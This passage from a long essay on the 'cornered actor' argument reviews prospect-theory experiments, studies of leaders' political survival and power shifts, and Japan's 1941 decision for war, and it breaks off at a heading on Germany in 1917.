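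This finding has replicated well, unlike many famous findings in psychology. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. With all countries pooled, 94 per cent of the results matched those from 1979. Within single countries, 81 per cent did (247 of 304 tests). Most effects were smaller than the originals, which is common when a large study follows a small one. Some problems failed to replicate in many countries, but no country had failures on most of the problems. No personal characteristic, including age and sex, consistently predicted who would gamble.

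Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem gives two groups the same choice in different words. The earlier problems compare different sums of money, so a sceptic could say that people simply feel differently about owning more and owning less. That objection doesn't apply when the outcomes are identical. Both groups were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 28 per cent of the first group chose the gamble, compared with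 78 per cent of the second.

Other samples show a smaller shift. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* reports an experiment in which 346 Chinese participants answered both versions. The share who gambled rose from 45 per cent when outcomes were described as lives saved to 73 per cent when they were described as deaths. The 45 per cent figure indicates no clear preference in the lives-saved version.

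The framing effect may also depend on leaving part of the outcome unstated. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman told people that 200 would be saved and 400 would die under the certain option. The framing effect disappeared. One possible reason is that "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so some readers take it to mean at least 200. Or people may stop thinking in terms of gains and losses once they see both. Either way, the result suggests that describing a settlement as a gain may not persuade a cornered government, because its own officials will point out what it gives up.

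### Do politicians choose differently?

Results from students and volunteers may not apply to heads of government. People who win power may be calmer about risk than most people, or they may have risen by taking risks that ruined others who took them. Two research groups have tested working politicians and got somewhat different results.

In a 2017 study, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis gave Dutch members of parliament standard choice problems with real money at stake, along with hypothetical political scenarios. The members departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. The scenarios included results for both votes and policy, to test which one politicians judge gains and losses by, and votes mattered more.

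In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to errors of judgment as ordinary citizens. The wording of a problem strongly affected their choices about risk. They were also more inclined than citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. This habit could keep a losing war going whether or not the leader has an exit.

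These experiments make it hard to argue that political experience stops loss framing from affecting people's choices. They are weaker evidence of how strong the effect is in a crisis, because a legislator answering questions in an office has no time pressure or enemy to face, and most legislators never decide on a war. The finding about votes may be more useful for the cornered actor argument. If politicians measure losses mainly by their own electoral prospects, a settlement that looks like a moderate gain for the country can still feel like a loss to the leader who signs it.

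### A laboratory test of bargaining and war

Prospect theory concerns one person facing fixed odds, but in a conflict the odds and the offers come from an opponent. Fearon's account of war depends on what the two sides can promise and what they know about each other. Kai Quek tested that account with a laboratory bargaining game in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Players could divide a prize or fight over it, and Quek compared how often they fought with and without each of Fearon's two causes of war, the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference.

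The first result is good evidence for the weak reading of the cornered actor argument. The players had no country at stake and no reason to feel desperate, yet they fought more when an agreement couldn't bind the side that was going to grow stronger. This suggests that people can follow the logic of the declining state's inequality well enough to act on it, which was far from certain because people handle probabilities badly. It also suggests that assurance matters more than mood, because the experimenter created the conflict by changing what players could promise.

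The second result calls for more caution, because an experiment can fail to find a significant effect if the effect is small or if players had too little reason to bluff. Real governments spend years hiding their strength, and they have far more to gain from it in a crisis than players do in a game.

### Losing and being cornered

None of the experiments described so far put participants in a cornered position. Readers of the disease problem faced a loss, but they could choose the certain option and leave. Loss framing requires only an outcome below someone's reference point, so it can apply to a prosperous state that has lost a trade dispute but still has several good options. An actor is cornered only when every option ends in a loss it can't accept. A government can also be cornered without loss framing if it has given up everything as lost and no longer compares outcomes with what it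 had.

Research on what some scientists call a desperation threshold comes closer to the cornered actor's situation. The idea is that people and animals have a line, such as enough food to live through the night, and that being slightly below it is almost as bad as being far below it. Suppose the line is at 50. Someone with a certain 60 should refuse an even chance of 20 or 100, because he could fall below the line. Someone with a certain 40 should take an even chance of 0 or 80, because the 80 would put him above it. He has no such reason to gamble if the best possible result is 45. For the threatened leader in the last section, the line is the result he needs to stay in office.

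In a classic 1980 experiment, Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird, two feeding places that gave the same number of seeds on average. One gave a fixed number and the other a variable one. Birds that were getting enough food to meet their needs preferred the fixed number, and birds that were falling short preferred the variable one. The hungry birds behaved as the cornered actor argument predicts, and they had a sensible reason to gamble, since an average meal wouldn't have kept them alive. No one knows how far this result applies to governments, which, unlike juncos, have rivals trying to work out whether their need is genuine.

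The threshold idea and prospect theory make different predictions about partial concessions. In prospect theory, each reduction in a loss helps, so raising an offer from 30 to 45 makes a settlement noticeably more attractive. For someone with a strict threshold of 50, the same increase makes almost no difference. A rival who keeps improving a low offer and gets no response might conclude that the other side no longer wants to settle, when the offers have all been below the threshold.

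An experiment could separate the effect of loss framing from that of having no acceptable option by varying them independently. Players might need 50 tokens to stay in a game that pays well later. Half would start with 100 tokens and hear that they must give some up, and half would start with none and hear what they could gain. Within each half, some players would be offered a certain 55 tokens and others a certain 45, with matching gambles that could get them to 50. More gambling among players who started with 100 tokens would show an effect of loss framing, while more gambling among those offered 45 would show an effect of having no acceptable option. Framing experiments vary only the framing, so they provide very indirect evidence about cornered actors.

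### From students to cabinets

Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, noted that prospect theory is widely regarded as the best description of how people evaluate risk "in experimental settings". Most of the remaining dispute is about whether it also describes decisions outside experiments.

Tversky and Kahneman offer several replies to the objection that small or imaginary sums tell us little about war. They cite work by the economist Colin Camerer, who found that people who actually played their gambles chose much like people who didn't, and a study of oil executives that found the same pattern with large imaginary gains and losses. They also describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still greatly overvalued small chances of winning, pricing a 5 per cent chance at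 about three times its expected value.

The Beijing experiment involved only gains, and it found little of the caution about probable gains that the theory also predicts. Researchers can give a student three months' income but can't ethically take it away, so they usually study real losses by giving participants money and then letting them lose some of it. People may not mind losing money they have only just received. The evidence about high stakes is therefore weakest for large losses, which matter most to the cornered actor argument.

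Governments also decide in groups. Vis (2011), in *Prospect theory and political decision-making*, asks whether individual attitudes to risk carry over to collective decisions. One minister in a cabinet may measure losses from last year's borders and another from today's, so the outcome may depend on who sets the terms of the discussion. Colleagues can talk a frightened leader out of a gamble, or they can all share his reference point and make one another bolder. We couldn't predict which would happen even with a complete theory of individual choice.

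The reference point is the hardest part of prospect theory to apply to politics. Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing is available, so their formulas can be used only once someone has specified the reference point. Experimenters set it in the laboratory, but political outcomes, as Vis and Kuijpers stress, have several dimensions. A peace treaty may give up territory, increase trade and badly hurt the leader at the polls. An analyst who sees a leader gamble can therefore always find some dimension in which the leader was losing. Anyone who uses prospect theory to explain Japan's decision for war in 1941, for instance, has to establish the reference point from what Japanese leaders said before they decided.

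Ordinary rational choice theory often fits the same events as prospect theory. *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy 2003) raises conceptual and methodological problems in applying prospect theory to politics, and distinguishing it from a plain calculation of odds is among the hardest. In the laboratory, researchers know that a gamble is worse on average than the certain loss because both are measured in dollars. A province or a dynasty has no agreed value, so a gamble that looks reckless may only show how highly a ruler values what is at stake.

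The framing experiments answer this objection best because they randomly assign the wording and keep the outcomes fixed. A person who cares only about outcomes should choose the same way under both wordings, so a difference between the groups can't come from how much they value the lives at stake. Historians can't compare two otherwise identical governments with different reference points. The closest they can come is to find one government whose view of what it had lost changed while its military prospects stayed roughly the same, and check whether its willingness to take risks changed too.

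## Statistical studies of leaders, coercion and war

Political scientists can compare several hundred governments, though no two are identical. Their datasets cover every war, crisis or national leader over many decades, so they include secure leaders who attacked and endangered ones who did nothing, whom lists of famous gambles leave out. But researchers can't find out what hundreds of governments thought of their own options, so they measure a substitute for being cornered, such as a leader's risk of a coup or a state's recent loss of power. Each of these measures counts some actors as cornered who had an acceptable way out.

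### Leaders who fear prison or death

Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that how leaders expect to lose office affects whether they start international conflicts. A president who loses an election usually goes home, but one overthrown by the army may be imprisoned, exiled or killed. In their theory, a leader who expects forcible removal, in a coup or a revolution, has little to lose and much to gain from a conflict, while the opposite is true of a leader who expects regular removal, for instance at an election. They tested the theory on more than 80 years of data about leaders and conflicts, and on the history of Central America between 1848 and 1918. Leaders at high risk of forcible removal started more conflicts, and those at high risk of regular removal started fewer.

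An earlier study by the same two scholars seemed to refute the idea that endangered leaders fight. It covered all leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that they became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Because the risk of losing office and the risk of a crisis can each affect the other, the study estimated both effects together. It found that a higher risk of a crisis made a leader more likely to lose office, which gave insecure leaders good reason to avoid crises. But the study treated all ways of losing office alike.

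Both findings can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose secure leaders start a crisis in 4 per cent of years. Of 100 insecure leaders, 80 fear an election and start a crisis in 2 per cent of years, while 20 fear a coup and start one in 8 per cent. Insecure leaders then average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 per cent. Insecurity appears to make leaders more peaceful, although fear of a coup doubles the rate compared with secure leaders.

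This is the closest statistical evidence to the case of a leader who gambles to stay in office, but it is less clear that the leaders who fought were gambling. A ruler who fears his officers may start a border conflict to get them out of the capital, or to have an excuse for arresting his opponents, and either could make him safer even if the war achieves nothing. Researchers also have to estimate the risk of a coup from outward signs, and they can't tell whether the ruler shared their estimate or had a safe place to go abroad. Such errors usually weaken the measured relationship, so they would make fear look less important than it is. But countries with frequent coups may also have more disputes with their neighbours, which would make fear look more important than it is.

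In a model Alexandre Debs and Goemans published in 2010, a leader will concede more to avoid war if the outcome of the dispute has little effect on his hold on office and if losing office would do him little harm. Both conditions fit democratic leaders better than dictators, which would help explain why democracies so rarely fight one another. Debs and Goemans found that the model also predicted which kinds of dictatorship went to war more. But types of regime differ in more than what happens to fallen leaders. A military government, for example, may go to war more often just because soldiers run it.

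The record on diversionary war, which a leader starts to distract people from trouble at home, is mixed. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) compared leaders in 48 democracies with term limits, using data on militarized disputes between pairs of states. Leaders in their final terms started more disputes than those who could run again, the opposite of what would happen if leaders fought to win votes. This suggests that elections restrain leaders, as Chiozza and Goemans would expect. However, some of the difference may come from greater confidence or experience, because where the limit is two terms, every leader in his final term has already won re-election.

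American presidents may be an exception. Researchers coded presidents' political ambitions for each quarter from 1816 to 2010 and found that the ambitious ones were more likely to start conflicts. But *The Political Economy of Warfare* (Glaeser, 2006) found no solid evidence that any American incumbent between 1896 and 1975 acted more aggressively to improve his electoral chances.

A leader's own views also matter. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, which covers 1919 to 2001, finds that hawks are more likely than doves to start a crisis, but the gap narrows as removal becomes likelier. This could be because doves become more aggressive when their position is weak or because hawks become more careful. If doves become more aggressive, an outsider who relies on a leader's peaceful record will underestimate how likely he is to start a crisis when he is in danger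 of losing office.

### Leaders who are losing a war

The gambling model applies most directly to a leader who is losing a war and must decide whether to stop. In a 2000 book, Goemans argued that the leaders most likely to fight on are those of regimes between democracy and full dictatorship. A democratic leader who loses a war will probably lose office but keep his life and freedom. A full dictator can survive a moderate defeat by repressing his opponents. A leader in between has made enemies by shutting people out of power but can't fully suppress them, so even a moderate defeat may bring prison, exile or death, and a disastrous one would bring him nothing worse. When he learns that the war is going badly, he therefore has a reason to take risks. He may also raise his war aims, because only large gains would buy off his critics.

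In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) tested this on 77 interstate wars since the Napoleonic era. He scored each losing state on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy and included the square of the score in his regression, so that regimes in the middle could differ from those at both ends. Losing semi-democracies fought about as long as losing autocracies, while losing full democracies stopped sooner. He also found no sign that semi-democratic losers fought unusually deadly wars.

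This is evidence against Goemans, but it isn't conclusive. Weisiger identified losers by the military outcome, but Goemans's claim is about leaders who learn during the war that they are losing, some of whom recover. The test also doesn't separate wars that ended in a settlement from wars that ended in conquest, so a leader whose gamble brought quick ruin would look like one who had stopped early. This biases the test against Goemans. The scale measures political institutions, such as how a country chooses its executive, rather than what happens to fallen rulers.

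Sarah Croco looked at individual leaders instead of regimes. In a 2011 article, she called a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during the war and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Culpable leaders achieved better results in war than other leaders. Domestic audiences were willing to punish them for defeat but spared leaders who had inherited the war. Both findings fit the idea that blame makes a poor settlement dangerous for the leader who signs it, so he holds out for more. But leaders often change during a war because it is going badly. Their successors start from worse positions and would get worse results even if blame made no difference, which exaggerates the effect of culpability.

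### States that expect to decline

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because its chances are better now than they will be later. To test this, a researcher has to know what change in power the state expected, and Weisiger uses recent change as a guide. For each war, he compares the ratio of the two sides' capabilities ten years earlier with the ratio just before the fighting. He measures capabilities with an index based on troops, military spending, total and urban population, steel and energy. If one side was twice as strong as the other ten years earlier and the two were equal just before the war, the ratio has halved and the shift scores 0.5. The average score was 0.28.

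Wars that followed large shifts were much longer and deadlier. With other conditions at typical values, Weisiger's estimates imply that the median war lasts less than two months after a small shift (tenth percentile) and about half a year after a large one (ninetieth percentile). The share of wars lasting more than a year rises from about 6 per cent to more than a third, and the share killing more than 100,000 soldiers rises from well under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

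Armies also took more risks in these wars. Weisiger treats manoeuvre warfare, in which an attacker drives deep behind the enemy's lines, as risky because the attacker may lose its best units if the enemy reacts in time. The predicted chance that at least one side would use it rose from about 5 per cent after a small shift to about 35 per cent after a large one. The predicted chance of conquest instead of a settlement rose from about 5 per cent to more than 50. Both results make sense for a declining state, which gains little from a modest victory that leaves its rival free to keep growing.

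The link between power shifts and destructive wars is not statistically significant without controls, though with the standard controls it survives many changes in measurement and method. The measure of power shifts also doesn't identify which side was afraid. A state that has been falling behind may expect to fall further, but one whose neighbour has suddenly weakened may expect the neighbour to recover. Iraq, for example, attacked Iran in 1980, soon after a revolution had temporarily weakened Iran. Iraq had just gained relative power but had reason to worry that Iran would recover.

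Other cases don't fit the measure at all. Britain entered the Crimean War fearing that Russia would take Constantinople, but Russia hadn't done so yet, and the war scores low. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high, although there is no clear evidence that either side worried about decline. Scattered errors like these should weaken the estimated relationship, so they are unlikely to have created it.

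A more serious limitation is that the dataset contains only wars. It leaves out every rising state whose neighbours adjusted peacefully, so we can't use Weisiger's figures to estimate how often a shift in power leads to war. If declining states attack only when their fears are unusually strong, the sample will also make the behaviour of ordinary declining states look more extreme than it is.

Researchers need to include states that stayed at peace to estimate the risk of war. In a 2015 article, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated the shifts in power that states could expect and found that larger expected shifts were associated with a higher risk of war. However, their estimates may differ from what governments with different information expected.

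Nuclear programmes are in some ways easier to study, because a bomb would shift power suddenly and foreign intelligence services can often detect the shift in advance. In a 2010 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined twentieth-century attacks on nuclear programmes and cases where governments seriously considered an attack. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the country that owned the programme, if the two had very different foreign policy interests, or if the owner was highly autocratic. Most programmes were never attacked. An expected shift in power therefore isn't enough to cause an attack, and what a state thinks its rival will do with the power also seems to matter.

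A preventive attack can also create a cornered actor. Weisiger finds the same sequence in several of the worst wars. A declining state attacks because it fears what its rival will do later. The rival never had such plans, so it dismisses the attacker's stated reasons as an excuse and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement. It then refuses to negotiate with the attacker's government and demands unconditional surrender. The attacker's leaders now have no exit, though they had one before they attacked. A researcher who looks only at the end of such a war may wrongly conclude that it began because the leaders had no exit.

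### Weak targets and strong coercers

A weak state threatened by a strong one can often end the threat by complying, even though it is the usual picture of a cornered actor. Todd Sechser collected 210 cases of compellence between 1918 and 2001, in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour, and recorded whether the target complied. The coercers usually chose much weaker targets, yet their threats often failed, and a larger military advantage did not make success more likely. Sechser's explanation is that giving in once encourages further demands, which a strong coercer is better able to make.

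The Finns reasoned in much this way in 1939, and this explanation does not assume that leaders like taking risks. Refusing a demand is also hardly the extreme and unpredictable action that the cornered actor argument predicts. A target that refuses may run a serious risk of war, but it can do so by keeping to its existing position.

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues coded violence directly in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), a study of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 for a project supporting US Strategic Command. They divided the start of each crisis into three moves: the act that triggered it, the response of the state that felt threatened, and the first state's counter-response. Their closest measure of being cornered is whether a state faced a threat of grave damage or a threat to its existence.

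Beardsley and colleagues found that when a state's opponent faced a grave threat, the state was less likely to answer restraint with restraint, and also less likely to answer violence with violence. They had expected restraint by a state with a lot at stake to bring more restraint in return, because nobody would mistake it for a lack of resolve. They suggest that states feel free to hit back when little is at stake, because nobody expects a total war, and hesitate when the opponent may be fighting for its existence. They rightly call this finding speculative, since they tested 18 hypotheses and confirmed only five, and this result contradicts two of the others.

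The finding concerns how other states treat a gravely threatened one, so it isn't direct evidence that cornered actors lash out, but it suggests a reason they might. If a threatened state's violence meets less retaliation than usual and its restraint is met with less restraint, violence becomes relatively more advantageous for it. A coolly calculating government in that position would then use more violence, even without desperation. Beardsley and colleagues therefore think that using violence to shock an opponent into reducing risks is more likely to work for a state with a lot at stake, provided others know how much is at stake. This gives states another motive to exaggerate the danger they are in.

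States also fought when they perceived little threat. All three moves were violent in 36 such crises, including border clashes between India and Pakistan in 2014 and between Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2016. Many of the 36 were territorial disputes in which violence was likely to stay near the border and far from either capital.

The measure of threat is a weak indicator of whether a state has an exit. A government may have a safe offer available even when its existence is at risk, and may find every offer intolerable when the threat is much smaller. If many of the gravely threatened states did have exits, any effect of being cornered will look smaller in the data than it is.

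### Crises that never start

All these studies suffer to some degree from selection effects, which arise when the cases researchers can observe aren't a fair sample of those in which the cause was present. Before one state threatens another, it considers how the target is likely to react. Beardsley and colleagues, citing Fearon, note that a challenger has already taken the defender's visible characteristics into account by the time a crisis begins. The challenger may well have considered visible desperation too.

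Suppose a strong state could press 100 weaker ones, of which 30 would lash out and 70 would give in. It recognizes 25 of the dangerous ones and leaves them alone. Of the 75 it presses, only 5 (about 7 per cent) lash out. A researcher who studies these confrontations will conclude that pressing weak states is fairly safe, although 30 per cent of the whole group would have lashed out if pressed. This bias makes the cornered actor argument look weaker than it is.

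Another bias works in the opposite direction. If 50 of the compliant states give in before anyone makes a public threat, the researcher sees only 25 confrontations. The target lashes out in 5 of them, or 20 per cent, which is three times the rate among all the states under pressure. Sechser's data on threats are open to both biases, and nobody knows which is stronger.

Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became less likely to be the target of an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Rivals may be wary of a leader who might fight to save himself. They may also expect him to fall soon and prefer to deal with his successor, so the finding doesn't prove that fear of a desperate leader held them back.

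Studies of who starts conflicts include leaders who stayed at peace, but they leave out the concessions that helped keep the peace. If a ruler who feared a coup stayed at peace because a rival made concessions, he appears in the data as an endangered leader who did not attack. The studies can therefore understate how likely such leaders are to attack when rivals make no concessions. A government that stopped making concessions because endangered leaders rarely attack might make attacks more likely.

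No dataset records which exits a leader believed he had. A ruler who turned down safe exile looks the same in the data as one who was never offered it. Combining these cases dilutes any effect of having no exit, so a weak result in these studies doesn't refute the cornered actor argument, and a strong result can't confirm it because leaders who had exits may have done much of the fighting.

### Threatened leaders and declining states

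Both rational models have some support, though for somewhat different outcomes. A leader's personal danger helps predict who starts a conflict. Chiozza and Goemans's evidence for this is the most useful for the cornered actor argument because it distinguishes leaders by what they stand to lose. Bell and Johnson's evidence suggests that expected decline also helps predict war, and expected decline is the more plausible explanation for which wars become very destructive.

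Weisiger's explanation is that a leader who fights for his own benefit depends on people who don't share it. As casualties mount, they learn how much the war is harming them and eventually ignore his orders or replace him, so his war can be long or intense but not both. Casualties don't weaken a fear of decline in the same way, because they don't reassure a state about its rival's future strength. About 10 per cent of interstate wars in the past two centuries have been both long and intense, but they account for 86 per cent of the battle deaths.

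The evidence that leaders' private wars stay limited is weaker than the evidence that power shifts make wars worse. If the argument is right, intense fighting should bring a quicker settlement in wars that don't arise from fear of decline. When Weisiger looked only at how quickly wars reached a settlement, intensity on its own had no significant effect. He found the expected pattern only when he allowed the effect of intensity to depend on the size of the power shift, and then only at the 10 per cent significance level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent.

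These studies can't show whether a leader acted as either rational model predicts or simply had a taste for risk, because they don't record the odds he saw or the terms he turned down. The two rational models are also hard to tell apart. Weisiger's regressions include the losing side's regime type but not what its leader expected to happen to him. If a ruler prolonged a war because he feared a coup, and the war followed a large shift in power, it would count as evidence that states fight because they fear decline.

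## Cases where cornered governments gambled: Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1917

Minutes and memoranda sometimes record the odds a leader saw and the terms he turned down, which the datasets do not. Many such documents survive for two gambles. In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, though its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war against them. In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had about ten times its industrial capacity. Both countries lost. These cases suit the cornered actor argument unusually well because senior officials claimed before each decision that they had no alternative.

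### Japan loses its oil

Japan invaded China in 1937 and by 1941 held much of the north and centre of the country, but couldn't end the war. In 1940 it allied with Germany and Italy. The United States opposed the war in China and gradually cut off Japan's supplies of aviation fuel, scrap iron and steel, but kept selling Japan oil. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient supplier was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

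On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders agreed to extend their control over Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and America. They decided this at an Imperial Conference, a meeting held before the emperor to approve major policies. Morton recounts what followed in *Japan's Decision for War*. On 24 July President Franklin Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's raw materials if it left the colony neutral. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina the next day, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark.

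Roosevelt didn't mean to stop all oil sales. He planned to release frozen dollars for some purchases and described the freeze as a noose that he could jerk now and then. But officials at the State and Treasury departments, among them Dean Acheson, wanted a harsher policy and refused every Japanese application. Record thinks Roosevelt discovered this only in August, after a meeting with Winston Churchill, and then let the embargo stand for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Netherlands had frozen Japanese assets too. Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade and came under much more American pressure than Roosevelt had originally intended.

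Japanese officials disagreed about how long the oil would last. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, predicted that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilians. In November the prime minister, General Hideki Tojo, predicted that the armed forces' oil would last two years and feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it waited. Record estimates that Japan had enough for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and less if it fought a major campaign. By any of these estimates, the navy would eventually be unable to move if Japan waited.

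### What Japan's leaders expected from a war

At the Imperial Conference of 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed that if diplomacy offered no prospect of meeting their demands by early October, they would "forthwith decide upon war", according to a translation titled *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Their minimum demands included that the United States and Britain stop interfering with Japan's settlement of the war in China.

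In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) expressed little confidence about war with the United States. He expected the Americans to fight a long war, which was what Japan wanted least. He thought even victory in a great naval battle would not end it, because Japan could neither invade America nor break its will to fight. If war came, he wanted Japan to seize the resources of Southeast Asia at once and hold a defensive position there. After that, he thought the result would depend mostly on national strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

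Record also quotes Nagano as telling a conference in September 1941 that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so must fight. That line makes the decision sound like a choice of honourable death. It doesn't appear in his statement of 6 September, though he may have said it in discussion. In the statement he urged the government to avoid war if it could, and after the freeze he had advised it to leave the alliance with Germany and reach agreement with the Americans.

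Japan's leaders did have a theory of victory, though a thin one. A paper prepared for the same conference conceded that an American surrender was almost out of the question and that the war's end was hard to predict. It expressed the hope that Japanese successes in Southeast Asia, or a British surrender to Germany, might turn American opinion against the war. Record adds that many officers thought Americans too soft and divided to bear heavy casualties. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, disagreed. In 1940 he had promised the prime minister six months or a year of success and said he had no confidence in what would follow.

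No one in the Japanese government had to defend an honest estimate of the odds of winning. The army had no strategy for fighting the United States and never seriously studied it as an enemy, because it considered that the navy's job. The army saw no need to worry unless the navy said outright that the war was unwinnable. The navy's leaders had spent more time in the United States and respected its power, but they never said so. The ministers and service chiefs deliberated at length, holding 56 meetings on the question between April and December 1941, but they avoided talking openly about what would happen if they lost.

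### Was withdrawal from China an exit?

The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed a settlement in November. According to Record, Japan could restore trade only by leaving its alliance with Germany and withdrawing from both Indochina and China. Hull's proposal can't have put Japan on course for war, because Japan's leaders had already set their deadline in September. They made the final decision on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

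On paper, this was an exit, since Japan would have kept its independence, home islands and trade, and the Americans had not asked for Korea or Formosa (now Taiwan). Some ministers thought a deal was possible. *The 6th Imperial Conference*, from the archive JACAR, summarizes the September policy as negotiation combined with preparation for war. At a meeting on 12 October, whose minutes JACAR also holds, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, said there was still room for agreement with Washington. Prince Fumimaro Konoye, then prime minister, had tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt, but the Americans wanted to settle the main disputes first. Konoye resigned in October, and Tojo, the war minister, succeeded him.

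The men who prevailed objected to the terms and to the demands that might follow. Withdrawal would have meant abandoning everything Japan had gained in China since 1937, in a war that had killed some 180,000 Japanese. It would also have left Japan dependent on American oil, so Washington could have threatened another embargo whenever it wanted something more. Japanese leaders feared that the next demand would be for Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931 and which the United States had never recognized as a separate state. Yoshimichi Hara, who presided over the emperor's privy council, thought that if Japan gave in, it would lose even its gains from the wars with China in the 1890s and Russia in 1904–05.

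Hara feared far more than the Americans had demanded, so the lack of assurance was at least part of the problem. The documents don't show whether a better guarantee would have been enough. The army might have refused to leave China even if Roosevelt had found a way to bind his successors. But a smaller demand would have tested this. In July Roosevelt had asked Japan to stay out of southern Indochina, and by autumn the United States was also demanding that it leave all of China.

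### Losses, decline and earlier conquests

In *Balancing Risks* (2004), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro uses Japan's war in China and its decision to fight the United States as cases for a theory based partly on prospect theory. In an article from the same year, *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, he argues that great powers take risks in distant regions because their leaders hate losing power, status or prestige. He argues that they persist in failing interventions as losses mount, and may even risk a clash with another great power to continue them.

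That describes Japan's course well. Before the war, Hara's reference point for any settlement was all of Japan's conquests since the 1890s. Someone who compared a settlement with the Japan of 1930 would have seen a secure country with a large empire.

The 1992 formulas give a rough idea of how much loss framing could matter. Suppose the leaders valued their whole position at 100 and thought war gave them a 20 percent chance of keeping it and an 80 percent chance of losing everything. A risk-neutral government would accept any settlement worth more than 20, while one that counted outcomes as losses from 100 would hold out for about 37. If the American terms were worth 30 to Japan, loss framing could have caused the war. But if the leaders agreed with Hara that they would eventually lose nearly everything by complying, the terms were worth less than 20, and a risk-neutral government would also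 have fought.

The commitment problem offers another explanation. In late 1941, Japan's navy had 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage. The Japanese correctly expected existing building plans to reduce that to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. In the Pacific, they had ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' three. Record calls their reasoning the logic of preventive war, since they thought a war was coming anyway and their poor chances would only get worse.

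In Fearon's model, a state that has already fallen behind has little reason to attack, but Japan was still losing ground in 1941. Suppose its chance of winning was 0.2 that year and would soon drop to 0.1 or less, with the cost of war at 0.1 and the discount factor at 0.9, as before. Fighting at once is then worth (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 1, or one year's possession of the whole prize. Once its chances have dropped, Japan can no longer gain anything by threatening war, so peace is worth only what its rival concedes in 1941. Washington would have had to concede the entire prize that year to make peace as attractive as war, and it was offering much less.

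This explanation fits the private record better than the idea that leaders feared for their own jobs or lives. The quoted discussions are about oil, tonnage and Japan's rank among the powers, and contain little about what would happen to the leaders themselves. But the explanation depends heavily on the belief that war was inevitable. If Japan could have lived safely beside a stronger United States, its relative decline was a much weaker reason to attack.

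Japan's earlier expansion had helped create both the embargo and the naval race. According to BU Today's *POV* (2016), Japan overreached in China and then refused to give up its gains. The army had wanted Southeast Asia since 1936. By early 1941, before the freeze, it was training troops for the tropics, the government was printing occupation money, and Yamamoto's staff was studying an attack on Pearl Harbor. This history doesn't refute the cornered actor argument, because a government can be cornered even if its own actions put it there. But it makes the embargo look less like the original cause of the war, because Japan was already preparing to take the oil by force and might have done so without an embargo.

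But the embargo did give Japan's leaders a deadline. The historian Akira Iriye, whom Record quotes, thinks it ended months of wishful thinking by forcing them to choose between retreat and war. The army and navy agreed on a plan for attacking several Western powers at once only after the freeze. Roosevelt had already predicted in October 1940 that cutting off the oil would drive Japan into the Dutch East Indies. None of this supports the theory that he deliberately provoked the attack to enter the war in Europe. A writer in Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, rejects that theory as contrary to the archival evidence. The embargo probably determined when Japan fought, and it weakened the ministers who wanted to wait.

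Even then, Japan could choose among gambles. Army planners liked the idea of taking Malaya first and bypassing the American-held Philippines to delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines would threaten its supply lines. According to Record, Japanese leaders didn't realize how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies. Japan's desperate need for oil explains its invasion of the Dutch East Indies much better than its attack on Hawaii.

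### Germany's submarine forecast

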